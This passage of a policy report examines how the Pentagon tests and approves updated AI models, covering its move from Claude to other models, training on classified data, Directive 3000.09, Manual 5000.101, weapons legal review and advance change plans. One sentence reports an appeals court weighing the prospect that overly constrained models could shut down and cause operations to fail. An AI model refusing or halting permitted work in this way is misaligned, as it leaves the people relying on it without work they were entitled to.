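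The deadline would be easier to meet safely if suppliers gave government testers each model before its public release. The Pentagon could also offer a new model for drafting and searching within 30 days but keep the old one in targeting software until that software has passed its own tests with the new model. This would require contracts that keep old versions available. According to Kim, Anthropic promises commercial customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and OpenAI promises at least six months for most models.

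### Moving classified work off Claude

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought the model could not do reliably, or for mass surveillance of Americans, which it thought existing law did not adequately address. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and said that no supplier could veto military operations.

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that Anthropic's services would end within six months, and the war with Iran began the next day. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave departments 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove its products. The Pentagon's AI chief said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving the operations in Iran to other models (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving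 to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the figure of about 90% on 10 September. He said all the work in the Maven Smart System had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but several people familiar with the matter said Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

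The BBC's sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's, unless the remaining use was outside Maven or they were describing an earlier arrangement. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play". Evidence from civilian software supports her view. In Kim's study, a typical migration added 6 lines of code to an application that only sent prompts, but 63 to an agent. Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model moved to another supplier.

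It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude entirely. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", supply chain work or the tasks that Anthropic refuses to allow, which does not rule out other uses.

Michael says the change has gone well, and that Maven users who have seen newer versions of ChatGPT like them "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and find xAI's Grok much faster than both. In the spring, Pentagon staff and contractors had told Reuters that they considered Claude superior and were reluctant to give it up. Both accounts report opinions rather than measured performance. Users may prefer a model because it writes confidently, and a faster model is not necessarily more accurate. If users compared the latest ChatGPT with an older Claude, part of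 the difference may come from the model's age rather than its supplier.

Michael cited no comparative evaluation. The Pentagon may have run one, since its usual tests compare a new model with a baseline. A useful comparison would give both models the same saved intelligence tasks, have graders judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and count invented facts and missed warnings separately. It should also use prompts written for each model, because prompts tuned to Claude over two years would put the new model at a disadvantage.

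Michael also said that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. A second model makes a sudden switch safer, but only if someone keeps every important application working with both. With 50 applications and three models, there are 150 combinations to test, and more each time a supplier releases a new version.

The courts have disagreed about the risk a supplier poses. In August the California court ruled that one of the two designations was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It noted that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously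 the prospect that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every supplier can do the same, and the Pentagon's protection is to test each new version before accepting it. This is another reason not to cut the tests short. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

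### Training on classified data

Language models on classified networks can read secret documents but haven't been trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the Pentagon is discussing letting companies like OpenAI or xAI train military versions of their models on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

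Such a model might handle code names, abbreviations and report formats better than one trained on public text. The gain could be modest, though, because a model can already look up code names in documents that a search program retrieves. The Pentagon plans to try the training on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. A fair trial would compare the trained model with one that lacks this training but has a good search program.

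The classified training also makes the 30-day criterion harder to meet, because developers have to repeat it on each new base model a supplier releases and then test the result. Kim found that fine-tuned applications needed a median of 693 added lines of code when their model was retired, because the tuned version did not work with the replacement.

Disclosure is probably the greater danger. A search program can check a user's clearance against a document's classification before retrieving it, but a model's weights carry no classification labels. A model that has learned from top-secret reports could repeat a detail to someone cleared only for secret ones, or the detail could influence a summary without anyone noticing. If 10,000 people each ask 20 questions a day, even one answer in 100,000 revealing something its reader is not cleared to see would mean two disclosures a day.

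The safest rule is to let people use a model only if they are cleared for everything in its training data. This works for a few broad levels of secrecy, but much intelligence is also restricted to people with a particular need to see it. Five such restrictions can combine in 32 ways, and nobody is likely to train and test 32 models for every new release. It would be more practical to train on widely shared material, such as terminology and report formats, and keep the most sensitive facts in documents to which the search program controls access.

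The trial on unclassified data could measure disclosure as well as accuracy. Testers could put invented secrets in the training data, ask the trained model about them in many ways, and count how often it reveals one.

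## Rules on when a changed system must be tested and approved again

Testers can measure how an update changes a system, but someone must decide whether the change is large enough to require a new test or approval. The main US rules for that decision are a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons and a 2024 manual on operational testing of AI. Both require testing after a change, but neither sets a limit on how much a model may change before it needs a new approval.

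### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do some defensive systems, such as supervised ones that protect a ship or base against sudden attack.

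A modified autonomous weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from before, and the difference takes the weapon outside what the officials approved. It is sensible to include the weapon's surroundings and enemy as well as its code, because a change in any of them can make the original approval out of date.

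The directive doesn't define "substantially", so whether a change needs new approval depends largely on how broadly officials worded the first one. Suppose they approved an autonomous drone for attacking tanks in the desert. A plausible reading of the text gives these results.

| Change | New tests | New senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more desert images of the same tanks | Yes | Probably not |
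| Retraining for snow-covered ground | Yes | Probably |
| Adding missile launchers as targets | Yes | Almost certainly |
| The enemy sets out decoy tanks, and nobody changes the drone | If monitoring shows a need | Not clearly |

If the officials had approved the drone for "armoured vehicles on any terrain", retraining it for snow would probably not need their signatures again. A programme office therefore has a reason to ask for the broadest approval it can get. The decoys expose a different gap, because the rule on new approvals refers to modified weapons and the enemy's use of decoys does not modify the drone. Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval, which should stop them from sending the desert drone into snow. But that duty helps less when the enemy changes its behaviour in the desert.

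The retesting rule is broader than the approval rule and also covers semi-autonomous weapons. After the first operational test, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive describes a weapon by its operating states (for a drone, these might be searching, tracking and attacking) and by a table showing which state can follow which. A new state requires additional tests, and a change to the table may require a new operational test of the whole system.

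This scheme suits ordinary software better than a neural network. After developers retrain a drone's recogniser, the drone still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order, but different vehicles may now cause it to move from one state to the next. If an update made the recogniser mistake ambulances for launchers, the table could stay the same. Testers could still order a full operational test, but the directive's clearest condition for requiring one would not be met.

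Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the directive also requires the three officials to verify that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is monitoring changes in its environment, data and use. The directive gives no figure for either requirement. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approvals in an urgent case. The waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules, so those presumably still apply.

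### Systems outside the directive

The strictest of these rules covers very little of the AI described so far. A mine-hunting drone is unarmed, so the directive doesn't apply to it. If US forces flew the Ukrainian Lupynis drone, they would have to retest it after a change but would not need senior approval, because a pilot selects its target. The directive is hard to apply to Maven and the language models that summarise intelligence, because it excludes systems that are not weapons.

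CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition that would count software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees a gap in the definitions but favours a smaller update.

There is a good case for including targeting software, since its errors can also lead to strikes. But three senior officials could not have kept up with Maven's suppliers, who sometimes retrained models overnight in early 2022. A more practical rule would extend the duty to retest to such software without requiring the three signatures.

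### A revision due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. In early December there was no sign of a public version of the update.

The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it. A law passed in December 2023 requires it to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, but not to tell the public. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine, which is unclassified but unpublished, describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg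 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If US forces move in the direction the doctrine describes, more of their systems will count as autonomous weapons, and the directive's wording on modified versions will matter far more.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should stop a supplier from quietly replacing a model, although the memorandum doesn't specify what evidence the government needs before it approves a change. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until about 3 October, to submit standard test methods, including methods for checking high-security systems in service.

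The memorandum's public text calls for the newest commercial models "without delay". It contains no one-month deadline like the one Kane and Chaudhry describe, but the memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may contain one.

### What the manual asks of testers

In 2023 the Pentagon's operational test office still lacked formal guidance on AI. It has since issued the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual covers AI systems bought through the Pentagon's acquisition system whether or not they carry weapons, so it applies to the mine detectors that the directive leaves out.

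The manual requires the programme manager to write down, in the plan for supporting the system in service, the criteria that will trigger new operational tests. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and whether they do so during a test, since earlier results would then apply to a different model. Testers must help make it possible to detect drift in time and to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. They must also consider whether compressing a model for a smaller computer has changed its behaviour.

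The main weakness is that each programme sets its own triggers. One office might order new tests when recall falls by 2 percentage points and another when it falls by 20, and both would comply. Managers also have to find the time and money for those tests, so they have a reason to choose a loose trigger. The manual could require them to justify the trigger and get the independent testers' agreement before the system enters service. A single figure for the whole Pentagon would make little sense, because missing a mine and missing a supply truck do very different amounts of harm.

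The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which includes language models. The test office intends to add both when test methods mature, although the manual already tells planners to allow for "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce. The office is being candid in leaving them out, since Richard and colleagues found that current methods can't support broad claims about AI agents. As written, the manual covers a mine detector, but the Pentagon had no operational test manual to follow in replacing Claude, a much more complex system.

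The manual was still on the Pentagon's website in April 2025, but it is unclear whether the manual remains in force unchanged after the cuts to the office that wrote it.

### What a programme office finds when it looks for guidance

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, a Purdue University study, tested how usable the rules are by following two invented programmes through them: a targeting system that combines pictures, radar and intercepted signals, and, for comparison, a flight planner with no machine learning. For both programmes, the study examined five concerns in the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software and rated the guidance on each as explicit, partial or absent.

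For the targeting system, the study rated only the guidance on testing as explicit. It rated the guidance on data rights, cybersecurity, human oversight and managing the system in service as partial. The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, so the problem is specific to AI. For managing the targeting system in service, a programme office has instructions to monitor performance but no standard way to detect drift and no threshold for retraining. The study warns that a team might therefore treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks that a model needs.

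One person did all the rating, so the results are an informed judgement that others might not reproduce exactly. The study's list of documents omits Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101. The manual calls for drift detection and triggers, so the rules are somewhat better than the study suggests. The study's finding that thresholds are missing still holds, because the manual lets each programme set its own.

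In another respect, the study gives the rules too much credit. It counts M-25-22, a White House budget office memorandum that supports contract terms on monitoring, rollback and the standards a new version must meet before deployment. But the memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), excludes AI bought as a component of a national security system. By law, that term includes systems for commanding forces and equipment that is integral to a weapon, so it would almost certainly cover the hypothetical targeting system. A military office can still use the contract terms, but the memorandum doesn't require it to.

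The June presidential memorandum called for a separate policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. That policy is supposed to match the civilian rules as far as appropriate, so it could close this gap.

In October 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, published a review in which it surveyed one official from each of ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this, and ten projects can't represent the more than 300 under way. Still, a programme that hasn't planned for monitoring is unlikely to have set a good trigger for retesting. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about the responsible AI guidelines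 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### Fewer testers and quicker approvals

Both the directive and the manual depend on the operational test office. It tells programmes which data to collect after a weapon's first operational test and how thoroughly to retest a weapon that has changed. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, saying that a review had found redundant work there. The number of tests need not fall by half, because the armed services' own test agencies run most of the trials. But the office's main contribution is its independence from the people who want a system fielded, and it now has half as many people to examine a growing number of AI systems.

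Congress has moved slightly in the other direction. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09. The act lets the Pentagon decide whether the framework will include a standard for retesting retrained models. The notices should at least show Congress how often officials use the urgent-need exception.

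One example of faster approval is a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, officials are to treat delay as a risk in itself and grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

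The ban on repeat reviews makes sense for hardware. If the Army has shown that a net-firing gun is safe to store and handle, the Navy gains little by showing it again. The ban is harder to apply to a retrained model. If new weights count as a new configuration, the ban doesn't apply. If they don't, a reviewer has to show that the new weights create a new risk, which may be impossible without the tests that a review would have required. The simplest solution would be to count every new set of weights as a new configuration and use a short automated test to decide whether it needs a full review. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version of the September text followed in November, so details may have changed.

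Congress may also change who does the testing. The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would allow a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command that both tests and uses its drones could approve updates quickly, and its crews would know what matters in combat, but it would also be judging its own equipment. In October it was uncertain whether the final act would include the provision.

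### When an update makes a weapon legally new

Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state party that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

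The treaty doesn't say when a modified weapon becomes new. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in its 2006 guide to these reviews that they should also cover weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. This is fairly easy to apply to a missile with a larger warhead. It is harder to apply to a weapon with a retrained recogniser, because the weapon looks the same and does the same job, but the facts behind the lawyer's opinion may have changed. Suppose the lawyer relied on tests in which a weapon mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, and an update raises that to five in 1,000. The update adds no function, but the lawyer might have reached a different conclusion had the tests shown the higher rate.

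A practical solution is for the lawyer to list the measured facts that the legal opinion depends on, such as error rates on civilian vehicles, the types of target and the terrain. Testers then check each new version against the list, and the lawyer reviews the system again only if something on the list has changed. This would also save time. The counter-drone memorandum allows about ten days for a legal review, so a navy that updates every six days could receive a new version before the review of the last one was finished.

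A list like this doesn't work for a weapon that learns in flight, because nobody can test in advance the weights it will have when it attacks. A lawyer could instead review the limits on its learning, if tests show that the weapon stays lawful anywhere within them. Such tests seem infeasible for an armed drone that can change many of its weights, so the lawyer should treat learning in use as a new function and refuse to approve it without better evidence.

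International commitments add little on updates. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, states that countries should ensure, "through processes such as monitoring", that the critical safety features of systems that learn or update continuously have not degraded. The wording is close to that of the US directive, but the directive requires testing after a change. The declaration's example is monitoring, which may detect a fault only after it has done harm. The declaration is also not legally binding.

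States agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019 at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. One repeats the duty to review new weapons, and another calls for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. None defines when an updated weapon counts as new. Negotiators have been working on a longer text since 2024, but no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

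Britain's Ministry of Defence published a more detailed internal rule, JSP 936, in November 2024. It has a wider reach than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI across defence, including systems that are not weapons. It requires teams to manage legal, ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for ensuring this. However, the people running each project still largely decide how big a change must be to reopen an assessment.

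### Whether every update should need permission

People who want faster updates argue that retesting every change defeats the purpose of a system that can learn. If each review took 30 days and developers finished a new version every six days, five more versions would be ready by the time the first was approved. Crews would be using an older version against an enemy that had already adapted to it. Keeping the approved version also carries risk, because its test results describe conditions that may no longer exist.

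The argument for retesting is that without it, an approval soon describes a system that nobody uses any more. If each of 50 small updates changes the answers on 1% of images, the last version could differ from the approved one on up to half of them, even though no single update looked substantial. Directive 3000.09 handles this well because it compares a modified weapon with the approved version rather than the most recent one.

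Much of the disagreement comes from treating testing and approval as one step. Software can test an update against a regression library and an independent dataset in minutes or hours, so the complaint about speed is a weak objection to automated retesting. It is a much stronger objection to requiring three senior signatures or a trial with crews for every new set of weights. A reasonable rule would require automated tests for every update and reserve the slower steps for updates that exceed limits agreed before the update was made.

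### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for AI in medical devices. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its application for a device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out how they will be made and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the tests in the plan. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

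A plan for software that identifies vehicles in drone video might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on new images of vehicle types already approved |
| Tests for every version | Regression library, independent dataset, comparison with the approved version |
| Limits | Recall of at least 85% for each type, and no medical vehicle marked as a target in 299 test images |
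| Changes that need a new approval | New types of target, a new sensor, weights that change in flight |

The 299 images would rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate of 1% or more on medical vehicles. A force might want a stricter limit for an armed drone.

Directive 3000.09 does not seem to prevent such a plan. A weapon needs no new senior review if an earlier approval covers it, so the three officials could approve a drone and a defined range of retraining at the same time. Manual 5000.101 already requires programmes to document most of what the plan needs, including how often they train their models and what triggers new tests. The plan would add numerical limits that someone other than the programme manager has agreed to.

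Advance approval works less well in war than in medicine, because an enemy can introduce a disguise or weapon that planners did not foresee. The most urgent updates are therefore the most likely to fall outside what was approved in advance. A plan can cover some of these updates, such as those for new disguises on known vehicles, because the list of targets stays the same. For an update that adds a new type of launcher, officials could grant a temporary approval that lets a few crews use it while testers finish their work.

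The plan also has to account for repeated attempts. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing the tests, and developers submit one every month, the chance that at least one passes within a year is about 46%. The limit on the chance of wrongly approving an unsafe version should therefore apply to the whole plan rather than to each update, as in the corrections that Feng and colleagues developed for reused test data. Officials could also make the plan expire after a year, which would require a new review of the limits and the test images.

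Programme offices are tempted to write broad plans, just as they are tempted to seek broad approvals. An approved plan that says "retraining as required" permits almost any change. In medicine, a regulator that doesn't make or sell the device decides whether a plan is too broad. The closest equivalent for US weapons is the operational test office, so halving its staff makes advance approval harder to introduce safely.
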